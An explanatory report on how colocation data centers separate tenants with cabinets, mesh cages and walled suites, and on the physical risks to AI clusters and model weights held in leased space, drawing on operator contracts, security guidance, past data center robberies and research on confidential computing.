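# Separating tenants in colocation data centers: cages, private suites and shared spaces, and what they mean for AI clusters

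## How a colocation building is divided among its customers

A colocation data center is a building where many customers, called tenants, keep their own computers. They rent floor space, electricity and cooling from the company that runs the building, called the operator. Two of the largest operators are Equinix and Digital Realty. Equinix's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, lists 280 data centers in 36 countries and more than 10,500 customers. Digital Realty owns and runs over 300 data centers on five continents, according to Morningstar's company profile, *Digital Realty Trust Inc*.

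The operator that rents space to tenants may itself rent the building from a third company, the landlord. Equinix, for example, warns investors that it could fail to renew the leases on some of its data centers.

### From the street to the server

Someone walking from the street to a server crosses several boundaries, and the operator controls most of them. The first is the edge of the site, usually a fence with a gate, or the outer wall if the building stands on a city street. In most data centers the operator is responsible for the security of the perimeter, the site and the building, according to *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023) from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a British government body that advises organisations on physical security.

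At reception, the operator's staff check the visitor against a list of people the tenant has authorised. Equinix's standard contract for US federal customers makes the tenant responsible for keeping that list accurate. The visitor often then passes through a mantrap, which *How to Speak Like a Data Center Geek* (Poole, 2013), an Equinix glossary, describes as a small vestibule that requires one security scan to enter and a second to leave.

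The operator also runs the corridors beyond it, which tenants, their contractors and the operator's own staff all use. The corridors lead to the data halls, large rooms full of computer racks. One tenant may occupy a hall, or several may share it. The operator is responsible for the hall's security too, but in a shared hall people a tenant doesn't know may get close to its equipment, as NPSA's *Data hall risks for owners* (2023) points out. NPSA also tells customers that they are responsible for limiting who can reach their equipment, however secure the building is.

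The tenant decides who may enter its own enclosure, and a lock, card reader or biometric scanner keeps everyone else out. The tenant's control is incomplete, because the operator normally builds the enclosure and fits the lock. The enclosure holds racks, which are open metal frames for servers, or cabinets, which are the closed version with doors, side panels and a top. Equinix's *How to Speak Like a Data Center Geek—Again* (2025) draws this distinction, though many people in the trade use the two words interchangeably. The operator's network cabling ends and the tenant's begins at a panel called the demarcation point. The tenant alone is responsible for its servers. Under Equinix's federal contract, for example, Equinix neither manages nor monitors them, and the tenant must monitor its own equipment and network traffic.

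### Enclosures, from one cabinet to a whole building

The smallest unit a tenant can usually rent is a locked cabinet, which is a closed rack in a room that other tenants may enter. Equinix typically puts these cabinets inside a shared cage with its own secured door, so other cabinet customers can reach them but people in the corridor cannot. Equinix does not promise on its product page, *Secure Cabinet with kVA-Based Power*, to keep a tenant's cabinets in the same secure area, so a tenant that orders several may find them in different parts of the building.

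A mesh cage is part of a data hall that the operator fences off for one tenant with metal mesh and a locked door. Equinix's *Private Cages* gives about 20 square feet for each cabinet position, so a cage for ten cabinets covers about 200 square feet. Equinix also sells cages with hard walls and shared cages that hold several tenants' cabinets, so a buyer should ask who else uses a cage and what its walls are made of.

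The private suite is the next size up, a room with solid walls that one tenant uses inside a shared building. Poole describes suites as larger than cages, with a biometric hand reader at the door and cameras covering the entrance. A tenant can also take a whole data hall, which is larger still. Equinix now markets suite- and hall-sized deployments to companies building AI infrastructure.

The single-tenant building, which one organisation rents or owns outright, is at the top of the range. Digital Realty has rented cold shells, which are bare buildings with a power connection, to large cloud companies that fitted them out themselves. Morningstar notes that Digital Realty has moved away from these in recent years towards buildings where it provides more of the service. Equinix has a separate line of data centers, called xScale, for a small group of very large customers, mostly cloud providers.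 "Single-tenant" describes who rents the building, so a cloud provider that rents one may still run thousands of other companies' work inside it.

Equinix publishes far more detail about its enclosures than Digital Realty does. Digital Realty's *Cages* has one line about shared and private cages and no specification. An older Digital Realty brochure, *Secure and Scalable Critical IT Infrastructure* (2019), lists cabinets of 42 to 52 rack units (a rack unit is 1.75 inches of height), cages from 100 square feet, and private suites that the customer can have customised. It leaves out what the walls are made of and how high they go, so a prospective tenant has to ask, though the enclosures aren't necessarily worse. NPSA recommends that operators hand over security details at the tendering stage, under a non-disclosure agreement.

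### Retail and wholesale colocation

The industry divides these products into retail and wholesale colocation. Retail covers cabinets and cages, which operators sell in small amounts and largely to standard designs. Wholesale covers suites, halls and buildings, which they sell by the megawatt on longer contracts. Operators therefore measure the two in different units. In its 2025 results, Equinix (2026) reported adding 23,250 retail cabinets and more than 90 megawatts of xScale capacity.

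No fixed size separates retail from wholesale colocation. Digital Realty divides its leasing figures at one megawatt, while *Top Colocation Trends in 2017*, from TeleGeography, includes an industry product chart that puts the line at about 300 kilowatts. On that chart, small customers get space within days on contracts of two or three years, while larger ones wait weeks and commit for five to ten years or more. Suites don't fit neatly into either market, and Poole says Equinix meant them to fill the gap between the two.

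Smaller leases also cost more per kilowatt. In the last quarter of 2025, Digital Realty signed leases of up to one megawatt at an average of $282 per kilowatt per month, about 56% more than the $181 average for larger leases.

### What stays shared

A larger enclosure keeps other customers out of more of the building, but customers still share a good deal unless one of them takes the whole building.

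| Enclosure | What the tenant has to itself | What other customers still enter or use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locked cabinet | The inside of the cabinet | The floor around it, the data hall, and the building's common spaces and services |
| Mesh cage | The floor inside the mesh | The rest of the hall, the air that passes through the mesh, and the common spaces and services |
| Private suite | The room | The corridor outside, and the common spaces and services |
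| Whole hall | The hall | The corridor outside, and the common spaces and services |
| Single-tenant building | The building | Usually nothing indoors, though the operator's guards and technicians may also work at its other sites |

Tenants share the entrances, reception and corridors. They normally also share storage space and a loading dock where everyone's equipment arrives. Equinix's *Colocation Products and Services* also lists shipping and receiving, rooftop space for antennas, rooms that tenants can rent as offices or storerooms, and cleaning and waste removal. For any given tenant, each of these brings people or goods into the building on someone else's behalf.

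The meet-me room is where network carriers and tenants connect their cables to one another. Cables that the operator runs between two parties in the building, called cross connects, often pass through this room. They reach it through trays, ducts or the space under a raised floor, alongside other tenants' cables. NPSA's *Meet-me room risks for owners* (2023) advises operators to limit access strictly, and suggests that they may decide not to let customers in even to inspect the security arrangements. Because a tenant may therefore depend on a room it has never seen, NPSA treats the meet-me room as part of each customer's boundary, even though the customer does not control it.

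Power and cooling come from plant that serves the whole building or a large part of it. In Digital Realty's *High-Density (HD) Colocation*, a product for equipment that uses a lot of power, the customer gets a private cage or suite, but the chilled water for the cabinets comes from the building's coolant plant. The operator usually also runs the building management system, the software that controls the ventilation and much of the other machinery.

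Finally, tenants share the operator's staff. Guards watch the building for all tenants, and technicians work on a tenant's equipment at the tenant's request, a service known in the trade as remote hands. Equinix sells it as Smart Hands. Under its federal contract, Equinix limits the work to looking at and handling hardware, such as unpacking servers, labelling them and installing cables, and excludes any access to the customer's data.

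### Why operators share so much

The most obvious reason to share a building is cost. Backup generators, cooling plant and a round-the-clock guard post are expensive, and a tenant with ten cabinets could not sensibly pay for its own. Sharing also saves time, because the building is already running when the customer arrives. Equinix's *Cages and Cabinets* advertises a standard cabinet with its power circuits and network panel already in place, and Digital Realty offers move-in-ready suites. In many of its buildings, Equinix aims to provide a cross connect within three business days, or within 24 hours for the premium service.

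The third reason, connection to many networks, explains why the industry first took this shape. A company with servers in the same building as its internet carriers, cloud providers and business partners can reach each of them over a short private cable. Equinix's *How to Speak Like a Data Center Geek* (2025) attributes colocation's advantage over single-tenant buildings to this proximity. Each new arrival gives others a reason to come, and Equinix now counts more than 500,000 interconnections among its customers. Operators also earn money from these connections. GlobeSt's *Digital Realty Sees Growing Interest in Its Meet-Me Rooms* (2005) reported that communications companies were already paying high prices for space in meet-me rooms, which then measured 5,000 to 10,000 square feet. In the last quarter of 2025, interconnection made up about 11 percent of the value of Digital Realty's new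 leasing.

How much these reasons matter to an AI tenant depends on what its machines do. Servers that answer users' questions benefit from having many carriers and clouds nearby, while those that spend months training one model need power and space above all, and a few good network links may be enough. Equinix associates training large language models with its very large data centers for cloud companies, and expects ordinary businesses to use models that others have trained there.

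### A licence or a lease

Under a clause headed "No Lease", Equinix's contract grants the customer only a licence, which in common law countries is permission to use a space without any property right in it. A lease gives the tenant such a right, normally over a defined space for a fixed term. Equinix still says in its introductory material that customers are called tenants because they lease space, as in any other property deal.

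The rest of the contract reflects this difference. The tenant may enter its space at any hour, but Equinix decides at all times exactly where in the building that space is. The tenant may not pass the space on to anyone else without Equinix's consent, which matters for AI because developers often run their models on someone else's hardware. If the tenant's equipment interferes with the building or with other customers, the tenant has one hour to stop the interference, propose an acceptable plan or let Equinix deal with it. Otherwise, Equinix can take reasonable steps, including suspending service. The licence also ranks below Equinix's own leases on its buildings, so a tenant could lose its space if Equinix lost the lease.

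Larger customers often sign true leases. In one, reproduced in Law Insider's *Deed of Lease* (2012), the hosting company Rackspace rented space from Fox Properties, which owned a data center of about 262,000 square feet. Another lease (Law Insider, 2011) has clauses on common areas, access and quiet enjoyment, the traditional promise that a landlord will not disturb the tenant's possession. It also has a clause headed "Relocation Right", so tenants with leases should still check whether the landlord can move them.

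A licence can also give the tenant some say over the shared parts of the building. In a contract with Transport for London, Equinix (2020) agreed that the customer could audit its own space and the common areas once a year, at its own expense. To someone judging a site, the clauses on relocation, entry and inspection probably matter more than the document's title.

### AI clusters and model weights

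An AI cluster is a large group of servers with chips designed for AI calculations, connected by fast network links so they can work on one task together. Some clusters train new models and others run finished ones for users. They have become an important source of business for colocation operators. AI workloads drove about 60 percent of the largest deals that Equinix closed in the last quarter of 2025. Training produces a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and a cluster must hold these weights to run the model. Anyone who copies them has the model without having paid for the training. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single storage drive.

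## What an AI cluster in leased space can lose, and to whom

AI developers often keep their model weights in buildings they do not own or run. They rent computing from a cloud company, which may rent its space from a data center operator. Each company in this chain has employees and contractors, some of whom can get close to the machines.

### How AI clusters end up in leased space

AI clusters are now commonly housed in leased space. CoreWeave, an American cloud company that rents out AI chips, leases or licenses its data center space from other companies and is only beginning to develop its own buildings, starting with a joint venture in New Jersey. At the end of 2025 it ran 43 data centers with more than 850 megawatts of power, up from 10 data centers and about 70 megawatts two years earlier. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, nine of the ten leading model providers use its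 cloud.

CoreWeave tells investors that it does not control the operation of these sites. Whether it controls the generators and fuel tanks depends on the lease and the number of tenants, so after a power cut it might have to wait for the landlord. It reviews its providers' security but cannot promise that their measures would stop a cyberattack. It also lists break-ins and misconduct by employees, former employees and contractors as risks to its sites. Companies include almost every conceivable risk in such filings, so this one is a poor guide to how often these things happen, but it is more useful for understanding what CoreWeave controls.

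The developers' own deals are now very large. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed in August 2026 to spend $45 billion over six years on capacity at a West Virginia campus run by the British company Nscale (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). *Reports*, a news story for IT Pro (Kobie, 2026), put the capacity at 460 megawatts. The two companies have since discussed a second deal of the same size, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*. The filings of TeraWulf, another data center company, also show a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

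Even a building designed for one AI developer may belong to someone else. In August 2026, Anthropic, the investment manager Macquarie and the Singaporean fund GIC announced a company that will build data centers and lease them to Anthropic. Under the plan in Macquarie (2026), the investors own the company and Anthropic is the "anchor tenant", which normally means the main tenant but not always the only one.

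Smaller AI companies lease only part of a site. Data Center Dynamics' *GreenSquare launches first phase of data center campus in Sydney, Australia* reports that Sharon AI, an AI cloud company, is taking capacity at a former IBM site. "Leased space" can therefore mean anything from a few racks to a campus with its own substation, and the risks of the two differ greatly.

### One chain of contracts, in Denton, Texas

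Core Scientific, once a large bitcoin miner, opened a mining site in Denton, north of Dallas, in 2022. It later converted the mining buildings into data halls for CoreWeave under a long-term colocation agreement, according to Baxtel's data center directory entry *Core Scientific*. CoreWeave planned to lease the capacity to OpenAI, according to The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025), which cites the Wall Street Journal. By January 2026, CoreWeave had more than 16,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations, running there, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026), which cites The Information.

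Core Scientific owns the buildings but not the land under them. Data Center Dynamics reported that the City of Denton agreed to lease the company 78.85 acres beside a gas-fired power plant. The city's utility, Denton Municipal Electric, sells Core Scientific power under an agreement that the city council amended in November 2024 (KERA News, 2024).

The chain therefore has four parties and three main links:

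| Party | Role at Denton | Known contract with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Uses the computing | CoreWeave |
| CoreWeave | Runs the cloud and rents the halls | OpenAI and Core Scientific |
| Core Scientific | Owns the buildings and provides colocation | CoreWeave and the city |
| City of Denton | Owns the land and supplies the power | Core Scientific |

None of these accounts mentions a contract between OpenAI and Core Scientific, or between the city and either of the two companies at the top of the chain, though such contracts could exist privately. Without a contract with Core Scientific, OpenAI cannot directly require it to screen a technician or keep its door records for longer. OpenAI has to ask CoreWeave, which can insist only if its agreement with Core Scientific allows it to. A developer in this position should ask to see the security clauses in the contract between the cloud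 company and the operator, because the cloud company's promise means little if the operator never made the same one.

The construction delays at Denton are a more ordinary example of the same dependence. Bad weather in the summer of 2025 kept contractors from pouring concrete, and design changes added to the delay. OpenAI's capacity arrived months late because of problems at a company two steps up its supply chain.

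Core Scientific converted the Denton halls for CoreWeave, so a rival in the next cage is unlikely. The main risk there comes from employees and contractors of the companies in the chain.

### Four kinds of loss

The most serious loss is the theft of a model's weights. Training an advanced model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, and the weights are the result of that training. A thief could also remove the model's safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that a thief would not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to release models carefully. Because copying leaves the original in place, the developer may never notice the theft, and if it does, it can't make the weights secret again.

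The second loss is altered hardware. Someone adds a device to a server, or swaps a part for a doctored one, so that the machine later leaks information or misbehaves. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* reports that Lava Labs ranked ten security risks of AI data centers, mainly by severity, and put tampering with hardware and its built-in software first. Lava Labs reasoned that such changes sit beneath the operating system, where they are hard to detect, and can affect a whole cluster. An altered machine can also give an attacker a route to the weights.

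Sabotage is anything deliberate that stops the cluster from working, such as cutting a cable, shutting off the cooling or damaging the machines. A training cluster works as one machine, so a fault in a small part can hold up the rest. Lava Labs notes that dense GPU clusters are extremely sensitive to heat, and that a failure of the building's systems does more damage in an AI data center. A burglar who steals servers to sell causes the same interruption unintentionally. Sabotage is usually obvious within minutes, unlike the copying of a model, and backups and spare capacity limit the harm.

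Finally, a tenant can lose information to people who watch the site. Someone who is often in the building can see when new hardware arrives, which suppliers come, how many staff work at night and when the guards change. Power draw and noise may also reveal something about what the cluster is doing. A competitor might use this information to guess when a new model is coming, and a thief might use it to plan a theft.

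Much of what a watcher would want to know about a large site is already public, though. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) gives the Denton conversion's address, floor area (478,685 square feet), estimated cost ($635 million) and purpose. The research group Epoch AI uses records like these, company statements and press reports to estimate that by September 2026 the site had about 262 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to about 253,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI also lists the date when builders were due to start fitting out the next hall. A tenant can't hide a campus of this size, so it should focus on protecting what the public record leaves out, such as staff routines, the layout inside and the timing of its work.

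### Five kinds of people

A neighbour's staff, employees of another tenant, have a legitimate reason to be in the building and often in the same hall, but no right to enter anyone else's enclosure.

Contractors repair servers, run cables, service cooling units and clean floors. The same contractor may work for several tenants and enter several enclosures in a week. Guards and other tenants get used to seeing contractors with tools and spare parts, so a contractor who handles the wrong machine may not attract attention.

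The operator's staff include guards, facility engineers and the technicians who provide remote hands. They control the doors, cameras and cooling, and usually have emergency access to every enclosure. A tenant has few ways to check on them, because the operator also keeps most of the records.

The landlord's staff matter only where the operator rents the building. They may look after the roof, the structure and the main power supply. A tenant may not know they exist, since it has no contract with the landlord.

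Outside intruders have no right to be in the data center, so they have to break in or get in by posing as someone who belongs there.

These groups can work together. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that a developer's own employees and contractors might copy or alter its models, perhaps with help from a foreign government or a criminal group. Such insiders are a risk in any building, and walls between tenants won't stop them. A shared building adds insiders whom the developer didn't hire and can't dismiss.

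The table sets the losses against the people. It describes opportunity, not how likely anyone is to use it.

| Who | Copied weights | Altered hardware | Sabotage | Knowledge from watching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbour's staff | Low, unless they enter the enclosure or share its computers | Low behind a wall, higher in a room of locked cabinets | Moderate where cables or plant are shared | High, since they can be there every day |
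| Contractors serving several tenants | Moderate, if they work on running servers | High, because handling parts is their job | High, and easy to pass off as a mistake | High, and across several tenants |
| Operator's staff | Moderate, depending on the tenant's encryption | High, if they do the tenant's repairs | High, because they run the power, cooling and doors | High, with access to cameras and door records |
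| Landlord's staff | Low, unless they hold keys | Low, unless they hold keys | Moderate to high, through the building's main systems | Moderate, from plans and power use |
| Outside intruders | Low for ordinary thieves, higher for a prepared team | Low, since a break-in prompts an inspection | High, but easy to notice | Low to moderate, mostly from outside the building |

Contractors and the operator's staff have more opportunities than the neighbours do in almost every column. A tenant that spends its whole budget on a stronger wall, then lets an unknown technician work alone behind it, has guarded against the neighbours but not against the people with more opportunities.

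### How capable the attacker is

Opportunity matters less if the person lacks the skill to use it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. Level one should stop amateurs, and level two should stop professionals who go after easy targets. Level three should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level four should stop the ordinary operations of the leading state hacking agencies, and level five should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

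The scale helps because insiders with the same job can pose very different threats. A cleaner might steal a drive just to sell it, with no plan for the data, but an intelligence service could also recruit, train and equip a cleaner. A lock that stops the ordinary thief may not delay the trained agent for long.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to level three, while others have made no public commitment. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that RAND's researchers thought reliable protection against the most capable states could take many years. A tenant choosing between a cage and a suite should therefore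 first decide which level it is aiming for. Good locks, supervised repairs and alert guards can do a lot against criminals and disloyal technicians, but a better enclosure alone is unlikely to stop a determined state.

### Could a rival rent the space next door?

Shah and Feldman (2026) argue in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a Chinese company does not need to hack an American AI developer, because it can rent space in the same building. Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Feldman is a law student who worked on AI for several federal agencies. Lawfare, an American outlet on law and national security, published the article in September 2026.

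They argue that colocation is widespread, and that an American company could be training its most advanced models one rack away from a tenant that Chinese law obliges to help Beijing's intelligence services. Short-term local contractors also routinely swap servers. A tenant or technician who is regularly in the building could get past the doors, cameras and records, then plant a listening device or replace a component, with less effort than a complicated hack would take. They see greater danger abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia, where American and Chinese companies are competing for the same scarce space and US regulators have little reach.

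**How common shared buildings are.** Shah and Feldman put colocation at more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. They don't explain how either number was calculated, so neither should carry much weight. The first counts buildings, and "public" presumably means buildings that sell space to outside customers, which makes a high share almost guaranteed. The second counts computing capacity, which is the better measure for AI, and it implies that about four-fifths of that capacity is outside colocation. Neither figure separates halls shared by many customers from buildings that one customer leases whole, though both can count as colocation. The figures show that the business is large, but not how many AI clusters have a rival nearby.

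Another tenant's equipment can be one rack away when tenants have locked cabinets in a shared room, or perhaps when only a mesh wall separates their cages. Developers don't train their most advanced models in such places. Denton had more than 16,000 GPUs in January 2026 and has grown since. Clusters of that size fill halls and buildings, so any other tenant is on the other side of a solid wall.

Some smaller clusters hold valuable weights. CoreWeave uses larger sites for training and keeps smaller ones close to users to answer their questions quickly. A model's weights have to be present wherever it runs, so a developer that guards its training campus well may also have copies in modest buildings in several cities. CoreWeave's average site grew from about 7 megawatts in 2023 to about 20 in 2025, which suggests that AI tenants are moving to larger spaces. Even so, Shah and Feldman's warning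 applies better to the copies at smaller sites than to the training runs they describe.

A rival also can't simply choose its position, because under contracts like Equinix's the operator decides where each customer's space is. Shah and Feldman say that vacancies have been close to zero for three years and that tenants take whatever they can get. That makes it harder both for a cautious company to avoid a bad neighbour and for a spy to get the cage beside a particular target. A rival with money and patience can probably get into the same building, and so into its corridors and loading dock, but getting the adjoining space would take luck or a helpful insider.

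**Identifying neighbours.** Shah and Feldman say that landlords rarely advertise who else is on the floor. Large tenants are still easy to find, because the trade press reports their leases and directories such as Baxtel track who rents from whom. This works against AI developers, whose deals make headlines, while a small company renting two cabinets stays unknown. Even a full list of tenants would leave gaps, since a cloud company on it may have thousands of customers and a front company's name wouldn't reveal its real owner. The list would also go out of date whenever someone moved in.

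A tenant should still ask about the operator's other customers. The operator may refuse to name them, but it can say how it checks them, whether it would give notice of a new tenant in the same hall, and whether it would put certain companies elsewhere. The tenant also learns something useful if the operator has never considered these questions.

**What being nearby adds to hacking.** *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) distinguishes a remote thief, who has to send a very large file out over a network the defender may be watching, from someone at the machine, who doesn't. Physical access to the server is a real advantage, but a neighbour in the corridor doesn't have it. Being nearby does give the neighbour a reason to be in the building, time to learn its routines and a chance to exploit a mistake, such as a cage door left open.

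An attacker inside the building also runs a risk that remote hackers avoid, because they have shown identification at reception and appeared on camera, and the police can arrest them. Shah and Feldman say that a tenant or technician could "easily" get around these safeguards, but they describe no case in which one did. Their only example is a Chinese-owned data facility that US officials shut down in 2024. It was near a missile base in Wyoming, and the officials were worried about surveillance of the base, not of other tenants.

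The article treats technicians and tenants together, but its argument is stronger for technicians because they have permission to open the machine. A rival that wanted access to a cluster might do better to recruit someone from the maintenance company than to rent a cage.

Shah and Feldman also point to real flaws in software and GPUs that let one customer see into another's work. Lava Labs likewise lists weak separation between customers and the reassignment of GPU machines from one customer to the next. But an attacker could exploit most such flaws from anywhere by renting time on the same cloud. They are a reason to examine the cloud company, because moving to a different building wouldn't fix them.

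Their practical advice is sounder than their opening description. They want companies with advanced AI systems to know who their neighbours are, and governments to set standards for access, staff screening and checks on hardware entering the building. They say two Biden-era measures that might have helped, one on identifying cloud customers and one on where companies could store model weights, are effectively dead. For now, tenants have to get such protections by contract.

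### What the record of break-ins shows

The best-known robberies of shared data centers are almost twenty years old. On 2 October 2007, masked men robbed a Chicago colocation center run by C I Host, a web hosting company. They cut through reinforced walls with a power saw, attacked the night manager and took at least 20 servers belonging to the company and its customers, according to a letter from C I Host quoted by Data Center Knowledge. It was the site's fourth break-in since 2005. ITBusiness.ca's *Data centre robbery a warning of what lies ahead* adds that the manager was working alone and the robbers held him for two hours.

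Accounts of the loss differ. Data Center Knowledge gives a figure of $15,000 and attributes it to the police. But its account draws on Goodin (2007), *Masked thieves storm into Chicago colocation (again!)*, which links the $15,000 to a single customer, a company that hosted game servers. Miner (2007), in the Chicago Reader, described the loss as about 20 high-end servers worth tens of thousands of dollars. The larger figure fits the number of servers better, so $15,000 was probably one customer's share.

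C I Host's lawyer said the robbers were likely familiar with the building's layout and the company's operations (Miller, 2007, *C I Host Responds to Chicago Intrusion*). That could equally point to an insider or to the earlier burglars, who had already been inside three times.

At about 9 p.m. on 6 December 2007, three to five men dressed as police officers arrived at a Verizon Business data center in King's Cross, London, and told staff that they were looking into reports of people on the roof. They tied up the staff and took computer parts, including motherboards, according to The Register (2007). The real police got the call just after 10 p.m. The site had uniformed guards, as Data Center Knowledge noted, but the robbers talked their way past them.

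Information Age's *Thieves strike London data centre* valued the stolen equipment at about £2 million and Data Center Knowledge at more than $4 million, nearly the same sum at the exchange rate of the time. The Register's *Data centre looted in multimillion pound overnight heist* (2007) cites a reader at an investment bank who said the bank had major network outages the next day, though the robbers apparently took no data. The theft for resale therefore disrupted a customer that may have had no connection with the stolen parts.

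Data Center Knowledge's *Another UK Colo Theft Hobbles* counted five equipment thefts from colocation centers in the London area between October 2006 and a break-in at a Cable & Wireless site in Watford in 2008. *Al-Qaeda Plan to Bomb British Internet Foiled* (Vaas, 2007) recounted British press reports from March 2007 that police had foiled an al-Qaeda plan against a London internet hub and arrested suspects who allegedly targeted Telehouse Europe. Telehouse housed servers for many customers, so an attack on the building would have hit all of them, whoever the target was.

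In a smaller theft, burglars took three network cards from a Verizon telephone office in Manhattan where competing carriers also kept equipment, and a handful of companies lost internet service for a full working day. eWeek reported that the burglary had raised questions about rivals sharing space in hundreds of similar buildings. Investigators were still working on the case at the time, and the theft alone doesn't show that a competitor was responsible.

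None of these cases is a confirmed attack by one tenant on another, and none involved model weights. They can't settle whether either has happened since. A robbery in which a guard is tied up gets reported, but the copying of a file might never be discovered. Victims also have reasons to keep silent. After the London robbery, Verizon refused to describe what the robbers had taken, and Information Age found that none of the companies thought to be customers there had admitted to being affected. The cases are therefore evidence about the risk of burglary, but very weak evidence about the risk of espionage.

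These cases are still useful evidence about burglars. The robbers in Chicago went through a wall and those in London walked in through the entrance, so strengthening only the doors or only the walls would not have stopped both. Both groups had an hour or more inside before help came, which is longer than most enclosures could withstand power tools.

Thieves also have more reason to take AI hardware now. Recorded cargo thefts fell from 3,854 in 2024 to 3,594 in 2025, but the average loss rose from about $200,000 to almost $275,000, according to Fortune (2026). Verisk CargoNet, which tracks such thefts, told Fortune that servers and other parts for AI are an increasingly attractive target. These thefts happen in transit, but the equipment is worth just as much once it is in a rack.

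### Encrypted computing when someone can touch the machine

If a tenant encrypts its drives and keeps the key elsewhere, a burglar who steals a drive can sell it but can't read the model weights on it. A running server is harder to protect because it ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to use them.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor encrypts the memory it uses, so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed statement that a remote customer can check to confirm the protection is on. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all offer versions, and Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes the promise as privacy on remote servers that users do not control. For a developer who rents, that would remove much of the need to trust the companies that run the machines and the building.

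In 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that the promise fails if an attacker can get inside the server. They recovered secret keys from the Intel and AMD systems with a device placed between the processor and its memory, as SecurityWeek reported. They could also obtain the attestation keys and use them to undermine Nvidia's protection for GPUs. An attacker with those keys could run an AI workload without protection while the customer's check still passed.

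SC Media reported that the equipment was cheap and available off the shelf, and that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. People well below the top of RAND's scale could therefore carry out the attack if they have the skill and the access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes a second attack from 2025, Battering RAM, that exploits the same weakness in how the processors encrypt memory. A real remedy needs changes to the hardware, but waiting for them isn't realistic as of 2026, according to the paper.

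Both attacks require someone to install a device in the machine. A contractor replacing a memory module could do that, as could a technician doing remote hands work or someone who intercepts a server before it reaches the hall, but a neighbour watching through the mesh or a hacker abroad could not. Confidential computing is still worth having because it shuts out the far larger number of people who control the software but never touch the hardware. But it works only as well as the tenant controls who opens its servers. Installing such a device normally requires switching the server off, so a tenant that inspects a machine after every unexplained shutdown has a fair chance of finding one.

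## Choosing a locked cabinet, a mesh cage or a walled suite

A tenant's enclosure determines who can get near its servers without breaking anything, and how long a break-in would take. Cabinets, cages and suites keep strangers at very different distances, but they may differ less in how long they take to break into with tools. A wall that looks solid can be quite weak, and operators publish little about how they build theirs.

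### What a passer-by can see and reach

Equinix's *Secure Cabinet* describes a steel cabinet that locks at the front and rear. The closed racks in Equinix's *Smart Build Accessories Ordering Guide* (2024), a draft catalogue, come with a combination lock. A locked cabinet keeps other customers from touching the servers and stops a technician from opening the wrong rack by mistake. It protects much less against a malicious person who has a reason to be in the room, because they can stand at the lock for several minutes without looking out of place.

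Separate cabinets also make a cluster harder to cable. Under Equinix's *Customer Installation Guidelines*, tenants in shared areas may not use the overhead cable routes themselves. Unless the side panels have openings for cables, a tenant has to order a cross connect to link two of its own cabinets. An AI cluster spread over several cabinets could therefore have a lot of cable outside the locked cabinets.

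A mesh cage keeps strangers outside a fence, away from the cabinets. Most of Equinix's cage walls are 2-inch (50 mm) steel mesh made of wire 0.15 inches (3.75 mm) thick, though some cages have hard walls. The allowance of about 20 square feet per cabinet position includes a share of the aisles in front and behind, so the tenant's staff can work on the servers without standing in shared space.

A cable, a thin tool or a very small drive would fit through a 2-inch opening in the mesh. Anyone walking past can count the racks, often recognise the make, and see who is working on them. A tenant can reduce both problems by keeping racks away from the mesh and turning screens and labels inwards. *The data hall*, guidance for tenants from CPNI (NPSA's predecessor), recommends leaving racks and rooms unlabelled and keeping the tenant's name out of other parts of the building.

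Finer mesh also helps, but it restricts airflow more. Tate (2026), a manufacturer of data center fittings, sells a woven mesh with 25 mm openings that is 79% open space, and one with 12.5 mm openings that is 64% open and weighs nearly twice as much. By the same geometric calculation, Equinix's mesh is about 86% open.

The solid walls of a suite stop people from looking or reaching in, though a neighbour in the corridor can still see who goes through the door and what they carry. The walls also prevent guards and other tenants from seeing someone open the wrong server, which they might notice in a mesh cage. Technocover's *Mesh Cages*, a manufacturer's product page, advertises full visibility as a benefit. For an AI tenant, privacy probably matters more than chance witnesses, as long as the tenant has its own cameras inside the suite.

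### Gaps above and below the walls

Many data halls have a raised floor of removable tiles on short supports, with cables and often cold air in the space underneath. If a cage's walls stand on the tiles, the space below is open to the neighbouring cage, and someone could reach or crawl through it, depending on its depth. In some Equinix buildings, the power sockets are also under the floor, directly beneath the cabinets.

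Equinix allows only its own employees under the raised floor. That rule should keep honest people out, but stopping anyone else depends on somebody noticing a lifted tile. Where the racks stand on a concrete slab, the walls can be anchored to it, so there is no space underneath for an intruder to use.

The top of a cage is often open as well. Tate's standard panel is 2.4 metres high, and Chatsworth Products' *Wire Cage Enclosures* lists walls of 8, 10 and 12 feet. Equinix promises "standard height" without giving a figure. Someone with a ladder could get over these walls without much trouble, and it is ordinary for a contractor to carry one through a data center.

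A suite can have the same weakness if its walls stop at a false ceiling, a grid of lightweight tiles hanging below the real one, and leave an open space above. The Singapore Police Force's *Guidelines on Forced Entry Protection* (2026) list false ceilings and dry partition walls among the weak spots that owners should strengthen when they install a rated door. A tenant should ask whether the walls run from the concrete floor to the concrete ceiling, and preferably look above the tiles before signing.

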